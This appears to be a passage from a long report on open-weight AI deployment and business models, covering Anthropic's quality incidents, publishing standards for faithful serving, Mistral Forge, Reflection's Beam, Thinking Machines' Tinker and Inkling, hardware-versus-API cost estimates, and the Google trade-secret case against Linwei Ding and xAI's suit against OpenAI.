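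Even with all of this information, Anthropic took weeks to isolate the faults. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

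Kimi's faults on vLLM were easier for an outsider to find because the template, the parser and the engine were all public. The engineer built the prompt by hand and sent it directly to the model, and most of the errors disappeared. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done that with Claude. But publishing the code would probably not have exposed the compiler fault much sooner, because reproducing it required TPUs and the right batch size.

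Anthropic stated that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", but its customers have to trust that this is true. Software outside the engine can also affect quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to Claude Code caused another round of complaints in spring 2026, although the weights and the programming interface were unaffected.

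### What a faithful deployment needs

On-premises customers are in a better position than people who rent a model from a host. They know which files they loaded, they can read the exact prompt, and nobody can redirect their test queries. They can also see the probability of each token, which matters because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on text alone struggle to detect quantization, while token probabilities reveal it reliably if the tester has a correct copy for comparison. (Text tests have improved since. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), they caught a cut to 4 bits every time on a model with 4 billion weights, though less consistently on smaller ones.)

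What customers lack is a standard to compare with, and only the developer can supply an authoritative one:

| What to publish | Fault it exposes or prevents | What it reveals about the production engine |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums of the weights, and their precision | Damaged or further compressed files | Nothing |
| Plain reference code for the model | Kernel errors | The model's design, which users of open weights need anyway |
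| Chat template, with sample conversations and their exact tokens | Malformed prompts | Nothing |
| Parsers, and any clean-up of messages before the model reads them | Lost tool calls | A little about the frontend |
| Sampling settings | Answers that are too random or too repetitive | Nothing |
| Test requests with expected outputs and token probabilities | Most remaining faults, including ones that appear after an upgrade | Nothing that the weights don't already give |

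The reference code can be slow because it only needs to compute the right answer for one request at a time. The developer can therefore leave out its batching, cache management, load balancing and fast kernels, which lower its costs. A developer can also write its reference version for a public engine. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives a launch command that selects a tool-call parser and a reasoning parser made for that model. DeepSeek's deepseek-recipe similarly covers templates and parsing.

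The Enforcer is a harder case because it works inside the engine during decoding. But a developer can publish the Enforcer's rules and let each engine enforce them with its own code. Moonshot advises hosts to constrain the output format in the same way. Moonshot withheld its programming test because the test depends on a separate system for safely running the code the model writes.

Expected outputs need some tolerance, since two correct deployments rarely agree on every token. A mismatch doesn't prove that a deployment is faulty. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services running the same small Llama model with a reference copy and found large differences, some of which could have come from harmless choices such as a different chat template. It makes sense to compare the prompt's tokens first, since they should match exactly, then the token probabilities on short prompts, and finally the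 scores on long tasks. A site should also repeat the tests at realistic load, because a fault like Anthropic's can depend on the batch size.

The developer should store the expected outputs with the weights instead of relying on its live service. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot plans to switch off its K2 models at the end of December 2026. A company that still runs K2 on its own machines will then have no official service to compare against. It can use EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the published half of the tool-call test and includes Moonshot's original replies.

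## Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines: open weights, closed training pipelines

Moonshot could help other companies run Kimi correctly by publishing templates, settings and tests, without releasing the software that trained it. Mistral AI in Paris and two American start-ups, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, each released a large open-weight model in the second half of 2026 and likewise kept most of the training pipeline private. All three belong to Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, but they plan to make money in different ways. Mistral licenses its pipeline to customers, Reflection keeps its pipeline in-house and hopes to sell services around the model, and Thinking Machines rents out its training infrastructure.

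### Mistral Forge

Mistral launched Forge in March 2026 for organisations that want to train models on their own data. According to VentureBeat, it packages the methods Mistral's scientists use, including data mixtures, software for spreading training over many GPUs, and recipes they have tested on the company's flagship models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* seems to support this description, reporting that the company trained its largest model in the same environment it offers to Forge customers.

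The product page, Mistral AI's *Forge*, divides the work into six stages:

| Stage | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Generate extra training examples, including rare cases and ones that reflect company policy |
| Model training | Train on large amounts of internal text, code or images |
| Alignment | Finetune on examples, train on preferences or use reinforcement learning |
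| Evaluation | Test the model against the company's own goals and catch drops in quality |
| Lifecycle management | Track versions of models, data, settings and training runs, and restore old ones |
| Inference | Serve the model on-premises, in a private cloud or on Mistral's machines |

A customer that trains on its own GPUs pays Mistral a licence fee but nothing for computing. Mistral doesn't list the fee on the product page. The customer can pay extra for help with its data and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that the company sees none of the data when customers train on their own clusters.

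The scientists may be more useful to some customers than the software. Finetuning can damage a model's handling of long inputs, as it did with Apertus. A bank's engineers might not check for this, but someone who had trained several models would expect it.

Mistral names several customers or partners: the chip-equipment maker ASML, Ericsson, the European Space Agency, the consultancy Reply, and two Singaporean government bodies (DSO National Laboratories and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency). For Ericsson, it adapted its coding model Codestral to translate old code from an internal language. Salamanca compared this with a manual migration that takes a year and requires six months of preparation per engineer. Mistral also trained a model to fill gaps in damaged manuscripts for a public institution, and another to write a hedge fund's private programming language. These accounts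 all come from Mistral and include no test scores, so they are better evidence of what customers want from Forge than of how well it works.

Salamanca also said that no other platform offered "real-world training recipes that work". That was too strong, since Ai2 had published the complete recipe and data for Olmo 3 four months earlier. But Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion weights, while Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion, and Ai2 doesn't send researchers to help companies use its code.

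Large 4 also provides some evidence of how much a good training pipeline can improve a model. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks on a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the improved model, but not the pipeline they would need to repeat the improvement on another model.

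### What a Forge customer keeps when the licence ends

Mistral AI makes its clearest promise about ownership in *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI*, a September 2026 announcement with the data-platform company Cloudera. Customers who train on their own data keep ownership of the data and the resulting model, and can run Mistral's models on air-gapped machines. The announcement doesn't mention Forge by name. Neither it nor the Forge product page covers what happens when a licence ends, so a buyer has to settle that in the contract.

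The weights should be the easiest part to keep. A finished model is a set of files, and vLLM already runs Mistral's published designs, so a customer that has adapted one of them probably doesn't need Forge to keep using it. The original model's licence still applies. Mistral Small 4 is under Apache 2.0, which permits continued use. Large 4 is less certain because Mistral planned to release it under a custom licence, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), which was published before the weights came out. A company that adapts Large 4 should check what that licence allows after the Forge contract expires.

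The training records matter almost as much. Forge tracks the datasets, settings and versions behind each model, which Mistral presents as a way to audit how the model was made. A customer that can export these records could try to repeat the training with a public framework. If the records are readable only inside Forge, the customer will have a working model that it can't easily update when its data changes.

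Customers presumably lose the training software itself. When Salamanca called Forge "an open platform", she meant that it would eventually train other companies' open models. Mistral doesn't promise customers the source code. They can inspect a run's inputs and test its outputs, but they may not be able to check the calculation in between. Liu and colleagues found the length bias by reading code, which a Forge customer might be unable to do.

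Mistral takes a risk too when it installs Forge on a customer's cluster. The customer's engineers can watch the runs and may learn the data mixtures and settings that Mistral is trying to sell. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to share these, but they will still have the knowledge if they change jobs. Mistral has the same problem with its own staff. VentureBeat noted that Devendra Singh Chaplot, whom it described as a co-founder, had just left for Elon Musk's xAI.

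### What Reflection published with Beam

In October 2025, Reflection announced a $2 billion funding round led by Nvidia. It planned to publish its models' weights but keep the datasets and full training pipelines private, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. TBPN Digest (2025) compared Reflection's business plan to Red Hat's: the model would be free, and large companies and governments would pay for tools and help to customise it, test it and build agents with it.

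Reflection released its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token, and its licence is Apache 2.0, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports. Reflection published more than the 2025 plan had suggested. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, lists these items:

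- the weights, in full and in several compressed versions
- recipes and code templates for finetuning the model
- tools for measuring how finetuning changes its abilities and safeguards
- a draft model for speculative decoding
- settings for several popular serving engines, and fused kernels that combine several operations

This covers nearly everything an on-premises customer needs, including some of the help that Mistral charges for. Reflection did not release the system that originally trained Beam. It only described how that system avoids mismatches between the serving engine and the trainer, a fault Yao and colleagues reported in 2025, and how it returns to an earlier point in the run when it detects certain data errors. The company says these methods kept its cluster running with almost no downtime.

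The reinforcement-learning run took four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, or about 7 million GPU-hours. This is more GPU-hours than the whole 70B Apertus run, which used older chips. Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks, an average of about four GPU-minutes per attempt, including training.

Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, explained one of the ideas behind the run to Marshall. To make Beam's answers cheaper, Reflection penalised it for every token it used. Done carelessly, this teaches a model to give up. Suppose that a solved task earns 1 point and each thousand tokens costs 0.02. A model that solves a hard task one time in five, using 15,000 tokens per attempt, averages

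$$0.2 \times 1 - 15 \times 0.02 = -0.1$$

The model would score better by stopping at once. If more practice raises its success rate to one in two, its average score becomes +0.2, so trying is worthwhile. Antonoglou said that with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns to be both successful and brief. Competitors can now use that idea, but they don't know the size of Reflection's penalty or the schedule for applying it, and they don't have its tasks. Finding good values could take many expensive training runs.

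It isn't clear that these secrets have given Reflection a lead. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that Beam scored 3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 41% for Large 4. Mistral chose the tests, and Large 4 is twice Beam's size, so the comparison is uneven. Still, Reflection needs a lot of customers for its services, because it spends about $150 million a month on computing, according to FutureSearch. Its own hosted version was free at launch, while partners such as Baseten could already charge for theirs.

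### Whether only a few companies can use the infrastructure

Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, defended the plan in 2025 by arguing that the weights are the most important thing to publish, because anyone can use them, whereas only a handful of companies can use the infrastructure that produced them. When Reflection unveiled Beam a year later, he said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

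His argument is right about software for the very largest training runs. Training every weight of a model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages that steady the changes. Large 4's 1.05 trillion weights would therefore need 16.8 terabytes, which would fill 88 Nvidia B200 GPUs of 192 gigabytes each, and processing text would take more. Few companies have that many GPUs to spare, and even fewer could make use of 10,500.

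Smaller models need much less memory. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion weights, so the same calculation gives 1.9 terabytes, or ten B200s. Two ordinary eight-GPU servers would be enough, with some room for the text. Many banks, manufacturers and universities could afford that. They are the kind of customers Mistral wants for Forge, so it could sell a training pipeline to more than a handful of companies.

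Laskin's argument is weakest for serving engines, because companies outside the AI business use vLLM. Red Hat, for example, publishes instructions for running Large 4's predecessor on a customer's server with Red Hat's supported version of vLLM. Reflection evidently recognises this demand, since it published both settings for these engines and kernels that speed them up.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama was far ahead of the more open Olmo in downloads, which is some evidence for Laskin's view. But downloads are a poor measure of how useful a pipeline is. One company may use a pipeline to produce a model for thousands of employees, and a published fix can help people who never download the code.

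Even where Laskin is right, his argument explains why secrecy does little harm but not how it benefits Reflection. If nobody else could use the infrastructure, Reflection would lose only the time needed to prepare it for publication. Competition seems a better explanation for the secrecy, because the few companies that could use the infrastructure are mostly Reflection's rivals, and publishing it would save them months of work.

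Those rivals may not have to wait long, because outsiders are publishing similar software. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes RadixArk's reinforcement-learning framework, which generates answers with SGLang and trains with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The framework addresses fault recovery and consistency between the two programs on mixture-of-experts models, two of the problems that Reflection solved privately. It is a much better substitute for Reflection's code than for its training recipe, because it doesn't include Reflection's data or the settings the company worked out.

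### How Tinker divides the work

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, launched Tinker in October 2025, nine months before it had its own model. Tinker lets users finetune open-weight models without owning GPUs. The company said it wanted to let more people research and customise advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils ‘Tinker’ to Cut AI Training Costs*.

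An ordinary finetuning service takes a file of examples and returns a model. Tinker gives the user control of the training loop, the program that decides what the model practises and how to reward it. That program can run on a laptop, because it sends all the heavy work to Thinking Machines. For reinforcement learning, one round goes like this:

1. The user's program chooses some questions and asks Tinker to generate answers with the current model.
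2. It scores the answers with the user's own code, for instance by running tests on a piece of software.
3. It sends the answers and scores to Tinker with a command called forward_backward, and Tinker calculates how each trainable weight should change.
4. It sends a second command, optim_step, and Tinker applies the changes.

The user can change any of this, such as the scoring rule, the mixture of questions or the formula that turns scores into changes. Tinker's software, which users never see, controls which GPUs to use, how to split the model across them and what to do when one fails. Users can compare the probabilities that Tinker returns from generation with those from training, so they could notice a mismatch, but only Thinking Machines could trace it to a particular kernel.

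Tinker keeps the cost down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone. Suppose that one layer of a model has a matrix $W$ of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is 8,192 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 8,192. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, and together they have about 524,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Thinking Machines can therefore keep one copy of a large model in memory and use it for many customers at once, each with a separate $A$ and $B$. A customer that rented its own cluster would have to pay for the full copy alone.

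Thinking Machines publishes the user's side of the system as the Tinker Cookbook, under Apache 2.0. It contains working training loops for supervised finetuning, mathematical reasoning, learning from human preferences, tool use, games between several models, and distillation of long instructions into the weights. It also has code for formatting conversations, running tests and choosing a learning rate for LoRA. A competitor can learn a lot about post-training methods from it, but nothing about how to run hundreds of jobs on shared GPUs, which is the service Thinking Machines sells. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* reports that Tinker charges per million training tokens and lets users download the checkpoints.

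Tinker is a poor fit for the on-premises customers Mistral is trying to attract. The scoring code stays with the user, but every question and answer goes to Thinking Machines' servers. A hospital that can't send patient records outside its own network can't use Tinker to train on them.

### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, licensed under Apache 2.0, with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison found the model card unusually short for an American laboratory, and he found almost nothing of interest in the separate document about training data.

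Thinking Machines also published a 4-bit version of Inkling and later a smaller model, Inkling-Small. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes both and explains how to deploy them. Customers could finetune Inkling on Tinker from the first day. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. This suits its business well, because anyone who downloads Inkling and wants to change it is a possible Tinker customer.

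Axios also reports that Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. By publishing its weights, Moonshot therefore helped a competitor build a model. Other developers can now use Inkling in the same way, though they can't see how Thinking Machines used the Kimi data.

Users who don't want to pay for Tinker already have an alternative. LMSYS reports that by the day of the release, Miles could run reinforcement learning on Inkling, with LoRA or on all the weights, and SGLang could serve one copy of the model with many LoRA adapters. Tinker users can download the models they have trained and continue elsewhere if they have the hardware. The 4-bit version alone takes up about 592 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4* recommends eight B200 GPUs just to serve it.

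The three companies' customers would therefore be in quite different positions if they wanted to leave:

| | Mistral Forge | Reflection's Beam | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays for | A licence, with data services and scientists as extras | Services around a free model | Training, by the token |
| Where its training data goes | Nowhere, if it trains on its own cluster | Nowhere, if it uses the published recipes on its own machines | To Thinking Machines |
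| What it can take away | Its data and model; the rest depends on the contract | The weights, recipes and kernels | Checkpoints and its own training loop |
| What it would have to replace | The training software and Mistral's advice | Very little | The GPUs and the software that runs them |

Forge customers are the most dependent on their supplier's software, which probably helps Mistral charge for it. Thinking Machines has made it easy for customers to leave Tinker, so it has to keep Tinker cheaper or more convenient than running Miles on a rented cluster. Reflection has given away so much of what customers need that it may struggle to find something to charge for, unless its engineers are much better than anyone else at customising Beam.

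### Fitting Mistral Large 4 on one server

An on-premises customer has to fit both the weights and the KV cache into GPU memory. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion weights, which take 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. Customers commonly buy GPUs in servers of eight. Spheron lists 141 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H200 and 192 for the newer B200, so a server has 1,128 or 1,536 gigabytes.

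Large 4's weights fit within the total memory of either server, but the engine also needs memory for its calculations and for messages between GPUs. If it sets aside 10% for this, the H200 server is 35 gigabytes too small to hold the weights.

The compressed version needs much less. Mistral reports that it runs on four B200s, and Inkling's 4-bit files suggest a size of about 640 gigabytes, because they use roughly 0.6 bytes per weight once the scaling factors are included. The last column below uses the 328 kilobytes per token of the hypothetical model in the first section:

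| Server | Weights | Total memory | Left for the KV cache | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s, one byte per weight | 1,050 GB | 1,128 GB | None | None |
| Eight B200s, one byte per weight | 1,050 GB | 1,536 GB | 332 GB | 1.0 million |
| Four B200s, compressed | 640 GB | 768 GB | 51 GB | 160,000 |
| Eight B200s, compressed | 640 GB | 1,536 GB | 742 GB | 2.3 million |

Large 4 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. With one byte per weight, the B200 server could hold one input of that length or ten of 100,000 tokens. Four GPUs could run the compressed model but hold only one 100,000-token input at a time, which is not much for a hospital with many doctors. Both setups could hold far more if Large 4 compresses its cache as strongly as DeepSeek's models do, so a buyer should measure the cache before choosing a server.

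A server can also quickly become too small for newer models. Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights, and vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends eight H200s for the 8-bit version. A company that bought a server with eight H200s for Large 3 would have needed compressed weights or more GPUs to run Large 4 ten months later.

Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that leaving out three Mistral-specific options in vLLM changes how the engine splits text into tokens, without an error message, and makes tool calls less reliable. Many of Kimi's faults on vLLM had a similar cause.

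### A server or the API

Mistral also sells access to Large 4 over the internet for $0.68 per million input tokens, $0.07 per million input tokens already in its cache and $2.09 per million output tokens, half its original prices. *Pixtral Large 2502 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from a price-tracking site, still listed about the same prices on 20 November, three weeks after Mistral released the weights.

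Take a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At those prices, it costs

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{\$0.68}{10^6} + 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$2.09}{10^6} \approx \$0.0089$$

If 90% of the input is already in the cache, as often happens in long conversations, the cost falls to $0.0034.

Server prices vary with the dealer and the size of the order. If a server with eight B200s costs $500,000 and lasts four years, that is $125,000 a year. Electricity and cooling might add $20,000, and half of an engineer's time $100,000, for a total of $245,000 a year. These figures are round assumptions, not quoted prices.

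| Requests a day | API, nothing cached | API, 90% of input cached | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,200 a year | $1,200 a year | $245,000 a year |
| 10,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $245,000 |
| 100,000 | $324,000 | $124,000 | $245,000, if one server is enough |

The server becomes cheaper than Mistral's API at about 75,000 requests a day with nothing cached, or nearly 200,000 with a well-filled cache. If the server cost only $300,000, the break-even point with nothing cached would fall to about 60,000. Mistral's discount affects the break-even point more than the hardware price does. At Mistral's original API prices, the server would pay for itself at about 38,000 requests a day.

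A busy customer might also need more than one server. A load of 100,000 requests a day averages a little over one a second, but most would arrive during working hours, when the rate could be three times as high. Any organisation that depends on the model would probably want a second machine in case the first fails, which would add another $145,000 a year even if the same engineer looked after both.

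Few organisations would save money by running Large 4 themselves at these prices. Mistral can charge so little because its GPUs serve many customers and are rarely idle, whereas a hospital's server does little at night. On-premises customers pay mostly for control. Their records stay in the building, the model keeps working without a network, and nobody can withdraw it. For a hospital with 10,000 requests a day, running the model on-premises would cost about $213,000 a year more than using the API, excluding any fee to Mistral for Forge. Google also installs sealed copies of its closed Gemini models in customers' data centres, on different terms.

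## Google: trade secrets in court and Gemini in customers' data centres

Google publishes some of its AI software but keeps secret the designs it uses to run its own data centres. It also lets customers run its closed Gemini models in their own buildings, but encrypts the weights so that customers can't read them or easily copy the model. Trade-secret law deters employees from taking the designs, and the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, tested that protection in unusual detail.

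### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into Apple's Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within about a year he had transferred 1,255 documents, or some 14,000 pages, as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports. Prosecutors focused on 105 of them, which they sorted into seven categories:

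| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. TPU components | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for Google's own AI chip |
| 2. TPU systems | Design and performance of the chips and of the machines built around them |
| 3. TPU software | How Google manages each chip, passes data between chips and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4. GPU systems | Design and performance of Google's custom machines for GPUs it buys |
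| 5. GPU software | How GPUs communicate, and how Google assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 6. Network chip | Specifications for part of the SmartNIC, a card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor |
| 7. Network software | Design of the programs that run on the SmartNIC |

The third and fifth categories cover cluster management, which Slurm handled for the Apertus team. Google's software has to keep thousands of chips in use, running Google's own jobs and those of many customers. The list contains no model weights or training recipes.

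While still working at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai that proposed to build a cluster management system. He sent its team a document that mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### What the prosecution had to prove

Ding faced one count of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each category. To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that the information was a trade secret and that he knowingly took or copied it without permission. They also had to show that he meant it to benefit someone other than Google, and knew or intended that this would harm Google. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

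Under the US Code (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for the western states, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, makes actual secrecy a separate requirement.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). But Ding's lawyers wrote in a motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) that the jury found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproved. The remaining 15 were enough to support every theft count. The law may therefore protect only a few of the thousands of documents a company marks confidential.

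### Value from secrecy

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents had little value by themselves. In opening statements covered by Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they told the jury that Google's advantage came from the billions it had spent on infrastructure, and that a single document was like one piece of a complex puzzle. Prosecutors answered that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a system that took Google more than ten years to build. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) attributes that assessment to the government's expert witnesses.

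The puzzle argument is stronger for some categories than others. A TPU's memory interface specification is of little use to a company that can't manufacture a similar chip, but a method for assigning jobs to GPUs could help anyone who buys a few thousand of them from Nvidia. The statute also counts potential value, so prosecutors didn't have to show that Ding had built anything.

The defence also pointed out that Google had patented much of the technology. Whatever a patent describes is public, so a company can't also claim it as a trade secret. But patents rarely include everything an engineer needs, and the details they leave out can remain secret. A patent on a scheduling method, for example, might explain how it ranks jobs without giving the settings Google found by experiment or the steps for recovering when a rack of machines fails.

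### Reasonable protection

Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, and required two-factor authentication. It logged file transfers and compared the location of an employee's login with that of their badge. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement. According to the indictment, Google also limited access to the seven categories to employees whose work required it.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the evidence the defence cited. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents. Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, yet Ding's lawyers found a cartoon marked "Confidential".

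Google's monitoring was also slow to detect the copying. Google noticed some new uploads in early December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. It searched his earlier activity only after learning, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then found the uploads from 2022, the first of which was 19 months old. A colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

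The law requires reasonable protection, not perfect protection, and Google's measures were evidently good enough for the secrets the jury accepted. A smaller AI developer without Google's security staff could still improve on those measures at little expense by labelling documents consistently and limiting each one to the people who work on its subject.

### Misappropriation and lawful copying

The defence said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. According to The Wire China, his lawyers described them as personal notes to help him remember his work. Judge Vince Chhabria still upheld the theft convictions. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Taking the documents with that intention was a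 crime even if the business never got going.

According to PolicyRisk's statute summary, *Title 18, §1839*, theft, bribery, spying and breaking a duty of secrecy are improper ways to obtain a trade secret, but reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. Google would have had no claim if Zhisuan's engineers had designed the same scheduler from their own experiments. It would also have had no claim if they had bought a product containing the scheduler and worked out how it operated, unless a contract forbade this.

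### Why the espionage convictions failed

Before the trial, Ding argued that he couldn't be charged with espionage because no foreign government had taken part. Chhabria rejected this, ruling that the statute doesn't require a government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended when he took the files. The timing weakened their case, because he made the uploads in question between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards.

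Prosecutors tried to close the gap by relying on Ding's download of the files from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria asks how the download could be the same crime when Ding had already completed the theft in April. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that the evidence suggested only that Ding had later formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

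On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to the summary of its memo in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

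Criminal courts punish the thief, and the sums they order may bear little relation to the secret's value. In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing one trade secret. The US Department of Justice reported an agreed loss of up to $1.5 million, although the judge called the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had seen.

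Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The government could impose them without proving to a jury that Ding had meant to help China.

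### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Google could show from its own logs that Ding had copied documents. A company that wants compensation from a rival has to connect the rival to the theft, and Elon Musk's xAI failed to do that in the suit it filed against OpenAI in September 2025. xAI claimed that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. She found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI encouraged the theft, or that the employees used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI, NC Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported. xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time. It accused two of them of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter had told them to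 do it, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*.

xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused because it should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. On 15 June she dismissed the amended complaint too, this time without permission to try again. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That ended the case in Lin's court, though an appeal court could still revive it. xAI also brought a separate action against an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

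xAI's difficulty was that the best evidence, if it exists, would be in OpenAI's private code. A company can usually force a rival to hand over such evidence only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Secrecy therefore protects a company that has copied a rival's code as well as one that has been robbed.

Much of what engineers know isn't in files. Someone who spent a year on failed training runs knows which ideas to avoid and can steer a new employer away from them without copying any code. Confidentiality agreements may cover this knowledge, but proving that an engineer used it is nearly impossible.

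### How staff and papers spread secrets

California, where many AI companies have their main offices, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. So how long a method stays secret depends a lot on how many people know it. If $n$ of them join rivals each year, and each has a chance $p$ of helping the new employer rebuild the method, the chance that it is still secret after $t$ years is

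$$(1-p)^{nt}$$

Suppose that 10% of the people who know a method leave each year, that a quarter of those join rivals, and that $p$ is 20%. These are invented figures, but they show how much the size of the group matters:

| People who know the method | Still secret after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 89% | 85% |
| 100 | 57% | 33% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

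A developer can slow the loss by letting fewer people see each part of the system, but engineers can't fix or improve code they aren't allowed to read. Broad internal access at Google probably made its engineers more productive, as well as making Ding's copying easier.

Google has also published some of its important methods. It described its file system for large data centres in 2003 and MapReduce, a way to divide a calculation among many machines, in 2004. Outside programmers rebuilt both from the papers and by 2006 had an open-source version called Hadoop. In 2015 Google published a paper on Borg, its cluster manager, having already released Kubernetes, an open-source program based partly on the same ideas. Papers like these disclose a design but not every detail, so someone who had read the Borg paper could still have learned a lot from the documents Ding took.

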